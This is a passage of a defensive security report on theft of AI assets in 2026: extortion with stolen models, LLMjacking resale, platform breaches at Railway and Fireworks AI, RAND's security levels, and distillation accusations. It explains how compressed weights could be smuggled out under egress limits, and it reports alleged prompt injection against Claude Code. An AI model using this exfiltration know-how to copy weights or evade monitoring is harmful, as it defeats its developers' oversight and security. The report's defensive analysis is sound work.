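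Research institutions are also good places to hide an unauthorized computing job because they already use a lot of computing power. An extra AI model may not attract attention, and an administrator who sees an unexpectedly high bill may treat it as a budget problem. Ticong recommends that institutions trace any sudden use of graphics processors to an approved project and a known user, and investigate it as a possible break-in if they cannot.

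## Extortion with stolen models, prompts and research, 2026

Unlike UNC6508, which spied in secret, several criminal gangs revealed themselves to their victims in 2026 and demanded money not to publish stolen AI models, prompts and research. Other criminals wanted free access to AI models, and could resell that access. In October, some of them broke into Fireworks AI, a company that holds other businesses' datasets and models, to get it.

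### The health-care organisation and the AI media company

In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated several extortion cases in which the thieves had taken AI material. The victims worked in technology, health care, pharmaceuticals, and media and entertainment, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Google's September tracker gives some detail on two of the cases.

In one case, attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a health-care organisation and threatened to publish both unless it paid, SiliconANGLE reports. In the other, according to Mitchell, attackers copied source code, prompts, skills, model scripts and secrets from a company that uses AI to generate media, then used them in an extortion attempt.

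Press accounts of the tracker do not name the victims or the gangs. They also do not report whether anyone paid or whether any of the files became public.

It is also unclear what "model" means in the health-care case. The thieves may have taken the complete weights, or only the code and settings for training the model. If they took the weights, this is a confirmed theft of the kind that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had not found as of December 2025. It would still be little evidence about the security of frontier developers, because a model built for one task in drug research can be small enough to run on an ordinary computer and would be far easier to copy out of a network than a frontier model.

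The list from the media company does not include weights. The company may have built its product on somebody else's model, or it may have had weights that the thieves did not reach.

Both thefts are better established than the theft from Mercor because Mandiant was involved. In the Mercor case, a gang said what it had stolen, but the company confirmed only the intrusion.

### Why thieves can charge for material they cannot use

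A gang that steals a drug company's model probably has no use for it. It could try to sell the model to a rival, but the rival would have to believe that the files were genuine, have the staff to use them and accept the risk of prosecution. Extorting the victim is much easier, because the victim can recognise its own files from a small sample and already knows what their secrecy is worth.

An example with invented figures shows how much a victim might pay. Suppose a company expects to lose $5 million if its model becomes public. It estimates that the gang is 80% likely to publish the model if the company refuses to pay and 30% likely if it pays. Paying would reduce the expected loss from $4 million to $1.5 million, so the company would be better off paying any ransom below $2.5 million. The calculation is the same whether or not the thieves can run the model themselves.

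The calculation also suggests that weights and research are the best AI material for extortion, since the victim cannot take them back. A threat to publish keys stops working as soon as the victim revokes them, and an open-weight model is useful to an extortionist only if a company has adapted it privately.

A newer model may make a stolen one outdated within months, so a gang has good reason to set a short deadline. Drug research can stay valuable for much longer because drugs take years to develop. The research may have been the more frightening half of the threat against the health-care organisation.

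The 30% is the weak point in the gang's offer. The victim is paying for a promise to delete the files, but cannot check whether the gang has kept a copy. The gang could also sell the files privately after taking the money. A victim that expects this will offer less, and should pay nothing if it thinks payment makes no difference.

### LLMjacking

Criminals who sell stolen access to AI models need working keys and customers who want to use a model cheaply, but they do not have to persuade the victim of anything.

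*LLMjacking*, published by the security company Sysdig in May 2024, gave an early description of the practice. Attackers stole cloud credentials from a vulnerable web system and tried to use them with 10 cloud-hosted model services. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day if nobody stopped it. By November 2026 Google had seen actual bills of more than $100,000 for a single day, and up to $1 million in total before the victim cut off access.

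Google published its findings in early November. Mandiant had worked on several cases that year in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Gangs often divide the work. Some specialise in breaking in and collecting access, as UNC6780 does when it sells credentials on. Others run services that Google calls LLM Mixers, which pool stolen access and resell it to subscribers.

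One of these services, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google concluded that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. The low price alone does not prove this, because other resellers have used free welcome credits to supply access. Google's stronger evidence is that it traced a supplier who provided Jet Night with stolen keys. That supplier made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

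The thieves probably earned much less than that, so a victim's bill is a good measure of the damage but not of the criminals' income. At $60 a month, Jet Night would need almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million.

Attackers usually get in with a stolen cloud credential. Some criminals also collect keys from public code repositories and test them with requests too small to set off an alert. In several of Mandiant's cases, the attackers turned on cloud AI services that were off when they got in, so even a company that does not use AI can receive a very large bill for it.

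Cryptojacking, an older crime, uses a victim's computers to mine cryptocurrency and runs up costs slowly. Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking because they can resell the access quickly. Sysdig now calls LLMjacking "the new cryptomining".

### The October break-ins at AI developer platforms

Criminals can steal many companies' keys at once from a platform that stores them. Developers build and host AI applications on such platforms, and put the keys their programs need in environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs. These keys serve the same purpose as the secrets in an AI configuration file.

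At least nine AI developer platforms disclosed security incidents in October, according to *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), a report for the Google-owned security company Wiz. *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (Infobae, 2026), an Argentine news report, put the number at 14 by early November. Wiz found no flaw common to all of them and too little evidence to blame a single group. One of the platforms, Zeabur, announced that it would close because of its incident.

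Wiz tracked two companies' keys after thieves stole them from one of the platforms. Within 30 minutes, someone tested each key with a single request. The first key then received 14 to 120 calls a day until the fourth day, when it received about 800,000 in 30 hours. The second turned up after a week in what looked like a resale pool and received about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, of which more than a million succeeded. The same version of the same program had checked both keys.

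Each victim therefore had days to notice the first test before the damaging part of the theft, but a test that adds only one request is very easy to miss.

Wiz estimated that the two cases together cost more than $100,000 at list prices. If the true figure was close to that, successful calls cost about six cents each on average, compared with a little under $2 in the Jet Night case. The cost of a call depends on the model and the length of the exchange, so the number of calls is a poor guide to the size of the loss.

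Railway, which hosts applications for developers, published an unusually detailed account of its break-in. On 20 October, an attacker got into its build system through a previously unknown flaw, copied Railway's source code, and used it to find a route to customers' stored secrets. Database logs showed that the attacker searched for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys. The attacker, or people who bought the keys, ran up about $740,000 in unauthorised charges, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

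Railway estimated that the attacker had decrypted the variables of at most 1.85% of its customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* notes that this is an upper limit, not a count of compromised accounts.

Railway suspects that the buyers wanted the keys for distillation, because distillation requires a very large number of calls. This is plausible, but Railway had not established whether the attacker ran the resale services involved.

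When Railway published its account of the incident, Amazon and Google had begun refunding charges for the thieves' use of their models, and OpenAI was considering claims one by one. OpenRouter, which connects programs to many companies' models, was enforcing its no-refund policy. Railway promised to cover whatever the providers did not refund.

### The two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers and lets them train models on their own data. On 6 October it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to read secrets stored with customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. In its first bulletin, on 9 October, the company said it had found no evidence that the intruder had reached models, training data or customers' queries.

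In a second intrusion, on 23 October, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day an intruder used that access to reach the machines and run what Fireworks called an "unauthorized workload", which affected more customers' data. Fireworks detected it the same day.

Fireworks has not publicly explained what the workload was. It could have been an AI model running at Fireworks' expense, or a program for finding and copying files. A job that only used computing power would not have affected customers' data, so the workload must have done more than that.

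The list of affected material grew over the following weeks.

| Date | What Fireworks or a customer had established |
|---|---|
| 9 October | An intruder had reached some customers' secrets. Fireworks saw no evidence of access to models or training data. |
| 13 October | Uber determined that the intruder had accessed its data, including drivers' personal information. |
| 2 November | Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which at first appeared to be synthetic test data. |
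| 6 November | Fireworks warned Notion that the data might include customers' information. |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirmed that the data included chat transcripts from Notion's AI assistant. |
| 9 November | Fireworks published an updated bulletin that added billing information, datasets and incomplete models. |

Microsoft's early finding that Midnight Blizzard had not reached its source code failed in the same way.

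Reports differ on what each intrusion exposed. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, links the "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" to the first. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists account and billing information and secrets for the first, and datasets and other AI-related data for the second. Both could be right if each intrusion exposed some datasets. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the second involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

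### Whether the thieves got customers' models

"Incomplete models" could mean models whose training had not finished, or finished models for which the intruders reached only some of the files. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the updated bulletin, describes them as unfinished model weights, which favours the first reading.

On that reading, Fireworks has acknowledged that intruders reached model weights belonging to a limited number of customers. The list of affected material does not include models that customers had finished fine-tuning for their own purposes. But the investigation was still under way in November, and Fireworks did not rule out finding more.

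It is less certain that the intruders copied the weights. Fireworks used the word "impacted", although much of the press coverage describes everything as stolen. CrowdStrike used the same word for the organisations that MURKY PANDA sprayed with passwords. The models therefore belong in the confirmed-access grade, or possibly a higher one.

An unfinished model of this kind is probably worth much less than the weights of a frontier model. Fireworks' customers typically start from an open-weight model, so only the changes from additional training are secret. The datasets may be the greater loss, because someone with a customer's training data can repeat the training and finish it.

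After the second intrusion, Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading or downloading datasets themselves and moved some training jobs to a more isolated system. It found no evidence that the intruders had captured prompts or answers from its live service, which by default does not keep them.

Fireworks announced that the evidence linked the first intrusion to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, whose business it described as LLMjacking. It did not name the group. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks also gave no information about who carried out the second intrusion, although other accounts attribute both to the same criminals. There is no public report of a ransom demand for the datasets or models.

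### Notion, Uber and Cursor

Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models for its AI assistant. It also used Fireworks' models to classify conversations for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use the assistant. The attackers obtained transcripts used for Insights. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected and that most transcripts did not show who had written them.

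The transcripts contained whatever people had typed and, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, the assistant's replies. A user who had pasted in a password or an unpublished plan may have exposed it. On 11 November, Notion revoked keys to its own service that it had found in affected users' messages.

Notion said Fireworks had agreed by contract not to keep its data. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) points out that Notion's notice did not explain why the transcripts were stored. Even if Fireworks' finding about its live service is correct, it would not have helped these users, because the attackers got their conversations from stored data.

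The hackers stole personal information about Uber's drivers that Fireworks held, including details from their driving licences. In *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*, Gil counts at least 7,870 affected people in three states, while Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers. Data that a company sends to an AI supplier can be valuable to thieves who have no interest in training a model.

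The break-in also spread to Cursor, the maker of the coding assistant. Someone placed a doctored version of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's store, which may have affected up to 5,000 users. In early November Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, suggested on a podcast that keys stolen from Fireworks had made this possible. He called his account preliminary, and neither Cursor nor Fireworks had confirmed it. According to Inc. Russia, Cursor stated on 13 November that the attack had begun with an access key it had given to Fireworks. Cursor said the attacker then found other credentials in the exposed information and used them to publish the extension.

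### How a search for computing power leads to models and datasets

The intruders at Fireworks seem to have wanted access to AI models, but they also reached customers' datasets and unfinished models. Model access and training data are often close together, because a company that trains a model may keep its graphics processors, data storage and keys for other services in the same cloud account. An intruder with a credential that has broad permissions can then start expensive machines and read the training data.

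Google saw criminals use such access for more than running models. After one LLMjacking intrusion, the attacker searched the victim's data warehouse (a large database used for analysis) for passwords and sensitive columns, and carried out operations in the victim's cloud storage that Google linked to data theft. Other attackers created extra accounts so they could return, one of them disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. Another attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, the gateway that UNC6780 had compromised in March, to turn ordinary keys into administrator keys.

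Most of this searching was for more credentials. But a thief who broke in for free computing power and finds drug research or a private model can try to extort the owner. No gang is publicly known to have moved from LLMjacking to extortion like this, but little would prevent it, since extortion requires only a copy of the files and a victim who wants them kept secret.

A company that discovers a fraudulent AI bill needs to check what else the thief could open with the same credentials, as well as revoke the key and dispute the charges. Fireworks warned that deleting the key from the platform that stored it is not enough, because the original works until the provider that issued it revokes it.

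## How model weights are protected, from RAND's 2024 study to late 2026

A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way it can revoke a stolen key, so it has to prevent the theft or detect the copying before it finishes. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* is a detailed public guide to doing both. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts for the study, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

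The researchers concentrated on weights because training them takes so much money, data and computing power. They cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights of such a model can run it for less than half a cent per 750 words. The researchers also considered weights easier to guard than a model's design or training data.

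At least one developer had already lost control of a leading model by then. Nevo and colleagues cite reports about a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model that appeared in January 2024. The reports describe both as leaks, not break-ins, so they do not contradict the finding that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights by intruders.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

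The study lists 38 attack routes in nine groups. Attackers in the cases described so far have used routes from seven of those groups, although most of the attackers were seeking something other than weights.

| Group of routes | Example from a known case |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Railway's attacker exploited a previously unknown flaw. |
| Using existing credentials | Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of a Microsoft test account. |
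| Undermining the system that controls access | An attacker used a flaw in LiteLLM to turn ordinary keys into administrator keys. |
| Going around the main defences | BRICKSTORM's operators copied servers without switching the copies on, so the security software in them never ran. |
| Attacks specific to AI | TeamPCP published malicious versions of LiteLLM. |
| Eavesdropping, or reaching networks that are cut off from the internet | None |
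| Physical access to equipment | None |
| Suppliers and their software | Attackers obtained Notion's and Uber's data from Fireworks. |
| Recruiting, pressuring or planting people | North Korean workers got jobs under false names. |

The two groups without an example may still be in use. Many of the national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Physical attacks can be cheap. The researchers mention a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

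An intruder often needs to use several routes in succession. UNC6508 probably exploited an old version of REDCap and then used a captured password to reach the mail system. But a single neglected route can be enough. A company might guard its main copy of a model well and still lose the weights because a researcher left a second copy on a less secure machine.

Linwei Ding's case is hard to place in the table because he used access that Google had given him. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk that companies should work hard to reduce.

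### The five Security Levels

Nevo and colleagues also sort attackers into five classes by skill and resources and define a Security Level (SL) for each. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A second login step, access logs, regular software updates |
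| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, encryption whenever they move, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders and industrial spies | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four independent layers |
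| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although Nevo and colleagues call them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and still lose its weights to an employee like Ding.

SL4 and SL5 can both involve attacks by the same governments. SL4 concerns standard operations, of which the leading state groups can each carry out more than 100 a year, while SL5 concerns the handful that a state gives top priority. A developer at SL4 is therefore assuming that no leading state will make its model a top priority. That assumption becomes riskier as the model becomes more valuable.

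The attacker classes describe the most that each kind of attacker can do, but skilled attackers often use much simpler methods. Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft by trying likely passwords, and UNC6508 benefited from a password that worked in two places. A second login step, an SL1 measure, makes both methods much harder. Basic measures are therefore useful even against states, though a state that fails with a simple method can try a harder one.

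The experts agreed most strongly on the importance of good basic infrastructure and confidential computing. Good infrastructure lets a security team see and control what happens on its network. With confidential computing, the hardware protects data while a program is using it, so an intruder who took over the server should still be unable to read the weights. Nevo and colleagues thought confidential computing feasible in the near term, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with large models.

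### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can slow theft by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An intruder who can send out at most 20 gigabytes a day without being noticed would need 100 days to copy it. If the intruder could first compress the file to a sixteenth of its size, copying it would take about 6 days.

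The delay helps only if someone might discover the intruder in the meantime. If the defenders have the same chance, p, of discovering the theft each day, the chance that the intruder finishes first is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of days the copying takes.

| | Full file | File 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,000 GB | 125 GB |
| Time at 20 GB a day | 100 days | 6.25 days |
| Chance of finishing if p is 1% | 37% | 94% |
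| Chance of finishing if p is 0.1% | 90% | 99% |

If an intruder has a 1% chance of being discovered each day, the limit stops most attempts to copy the full file, but compressing the file first removes nearly all of that benefit. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the intruder will probably succeed even without compression. A developer that sets a limit but rarely looks for intruders therefore gains little protection. BRICKSTORM's operators stayed hidden for 393 days on average, which would be long enough to copy the full file almost four times.

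The lower figure for p comes from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They studied an intruder who has taken over a server running the model and must smuggle the weights out among the answers the server sends to users. They estimate that compression reduces the time needed from months to days for a model the size of GPT-4.

To restore the 100 days, the developer in the example would have to cut the limit to 1.25 gigabytes a day. That may be impossible on machines that serve the public. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users, each of whom receives about 10 pages of text. Those pages alone come to 3 terabytes a day, which is more than the whole model. The developer could not limit total traffic even to 20 gigabytes a day, so it would have to look for stolen data in much larger legitimate traffic.

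Pictures, sound and video make this harder because they involve far more data. By the same estimates, one picture a day per user increases the traffic about fiftyfold. The researchers suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images and speech, so that its servers need to send only text.

RAND's experts had already disagreed about such limits in 2024. Some thought they would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. Both views could be right, depending on the system. A storage server that seldom needs to send data out can have a very low limit, but a research team that moves models between machines every day would keep asking for exceptions.

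The 16-fold figure is less certain than it looks. Brown and colleagues obtained it with a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose score on a standard knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9% after compression and retraining. The actual compression was closer to 14-fold, so the theft in the example would take about 7 days instead of 6. A 7-billion-parameter model did much worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 11-fold compression, although the researchers had retrained it on much less text.

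The researchers think larger models may be easier to compress, but their evidence is weak. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the model still worked. These results don't show that a thief could shrink a frontier model 16-fold and keep most of its abilities. A developer that sets a limit should still allow for some compression, since companies often run models at a half or a quarter of their original size.

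Brown and colleagues also tested three countermeasures:

- **Making the weights harder to compress.** Extra training made compression 3% to 10% more costly. If that means a file up to 10% larger, it would add at most 15 hours to the six-day theft.
- **Changing the weights at intervals.** The developer keeps rearranging the numbers in a way that leaves the model's answers the same, so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model seemed much harder.
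- **Watermarking.** The developer hides a short code in the weights that records where and when that copy was in use. The code survived a modest amount of further training, but the researchers did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose.

They preferred watermarking because it is cheap and fairly robust. It could provide some of the evidence missing from many of the known cases, though it does not prevent theft. If a suspicious model appeared online, the original developer could show that it was a stolen copy and perhaps learn which data centre it came from. If a spy agency kept the model on its own computers, nobody else could check it for the watermark.

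An employee can avoid the limit on network transfers by copying weights to a portable drive, so RAND's SL5 also restricts how much data even authorised staff can take out of the room.

### Whether these defences would stop a determined state

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state. They added that some of the necessary equipment did not exist and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

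One reason for this pessimism is that outsiders may overestimate what an attack costs a state, and so underestimate how likely one is. A state that keeps a stock of new software flaws can use the same flaw against many targets. If finding one in a popular browser costs $500,000, few attackers would spend that much on one company, but each further attack with the same flaw costs the state far less. The researchers also expected the most capable states to have methods that the public does not know about.

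Some of the experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Nevo and colleagues found much more agreement about weak attackers than strong ones, probably because there is more public evidence about the weak ones.

The main argument against stricter measures is that they would hinder work, particularly research. The experts disagreed most about measures that would interfere with productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts access to a few dozen people at most. Others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The study does not identify which views came from the companies' own staff.

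Better software could settle part of this dispute by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it, so that a company could safely give more of them access. But a company that sells access to a model must keep a working copy on machines that customers can reach over the internet. SL5 calls for a completely isolated network, and Nevo and colleagues concluded that developers could not meet SL5 for models in public use without further research and new hardware.

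Developers have made their own security promises. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that ties a model's protection to its capabilities, and OpenAI published the first version of a similar framework that December. Such policies often define their security levels by the attackers each level should stop, as RAND does. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues found that these policies still lacked concrete plans for security measures.

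A developer's security promise covers only the attackers it includes, so a promise to stop criminal gangs does not extend to states, and one that leaves out insiders would miss a case like Ding's. RAND's levels are a useful measure, but Nevo and colleagues described them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that claims to have reached SL3 is therefore giving its own judgement unless someone independent has checked.

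In their July 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be" taking the measures at the lower levels. This was an expectation that was not based on an inspection. They thought protecting such insights against highly capable states could take years of preparation and might require government help.

### Copying a model's abilities without breaking in

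Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent distillation, which needs only a model's answers. RAND included it among the 38 routes.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security. At 500 words each, the answers would total about 48 gigabytes, less than 3% of the 2-terabyte file in the earlier example, and they would have left Anthropic's servers as ordinary answers to customers. A limit designed to stop someone from copying the weights would not have blocked them.

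On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies that Anthropic had named. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy.

The agencies said DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against four American model families since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). They said DeepSeek's widely reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it got through these campaigns. They also said Z.AI had taken billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

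The advisory describes false accounts and a grey market of resellers that hide where requests come from, but press coverage of it mentions no theft of weights. MiniMax's alleged conduct comes closest to an intrusion. The agencies said it had attempted prompt injection against the coding assistant Claude Code, meaning it had tried to slip hostile instructions into what the model reads.

Limits on individual accounts are a weak defence against this. RAND's SL3 includes a cap on requests per set of credentials, but the agencies found that the companies spread their requests over pools of paid accounts to stay below such caps, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A developer therefore has to detect when many accounts belong to the same customer, for example because they act together or are active 24 hours a day.

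The agencies advised American developers to improve this kind of detection, share information with cloud companies and resellers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected to the last suggestion because a developer will sometimes suspect the wrong person, and an ordinary customer could then receive worse answers without ever finding out.

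The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role. They judged that the campaigns "likely" took place with its awareness, which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. According to *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, in the state-run Global Times, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies had disclosed that they had "extensively distilled Chinese models". The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese AI companies.

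The ministry is right that distillation is common and often legitimate, but most of its statement defended the technique in general and did not answer the claims about particular companies. The disagreement is about permission. A company that publishes an open-weight model has invited others to use it, whereas closed developers restrict who may use their models and where. The ministry complained that American companies' user agreements contain unfair terms, including overly broad geographic restrictions.

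A distilled copy is also less valuable than stolen weights. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, acknowledged in the April 2026 White House memo that foreign companies could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Stronger protection for weights may still push more rivals towards distillation, since an imperfect copy that needs no break-in can be more attractive than a perfect one that requires months inside a guarded network.

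### What these measures do for documents and configuration files

The general security measures in RAND's lower levels protect documents and configuration files as well as weights. A second login step, prompt software updates, access logs and checks on suppliers make it harder to get into a network, whatever the intruder wants from it. Programmes that watch for dishonest employees also help protect all three.

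The measures that depend on a model's size do not protect documents or configuration files. An intruder could send out a one-megabyte research paper in about four seconds under a limit of 20 gigabytes a day, or in just over a minute under the tighter limit of 1.25 gigabytes. Configuration files are usually much smaller. Watermarks in the weights cannot help trace either kind of file.

Isolation works better for weights than for most other material. A developer can keep weights behind software that returns only the model's answers, but colleagues have to read a research plan to use it, and a configuration file has to be on the machine whose software it controls. But the developer can move the secrets in that file to a protected store and replace them often, so a thief who copies the file gets only settings and prompts.

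Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend protecting research knowledge through compartmentalisation, which means dividing it so that few people or computers hold all of it. They set out five levels of protection for algorithmic insights, to be added to suitable protection for the weights. They also identified 44 attack routes, many of which involve people more than computers. For example, limits on network traffic cannot prevent an employee from giving away a valuable technique in a casual conversation or a conference talk.

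At the higher levels, companies would have to vet staff intensively, put some research in isolated buildings and restrict travel and communication. The researchers expect these measures to hinder daily work more than strict protection of weights does, because the knowledge is spread among so many people and conversations. A developer can reasonably protect weights and insights to different levels. The researchers give the example of a company that protects its weights to level 4 and its insights only to level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Known thefts are a reason to question that choice, since intruders have repeatedly taken messages, source code and other documents.
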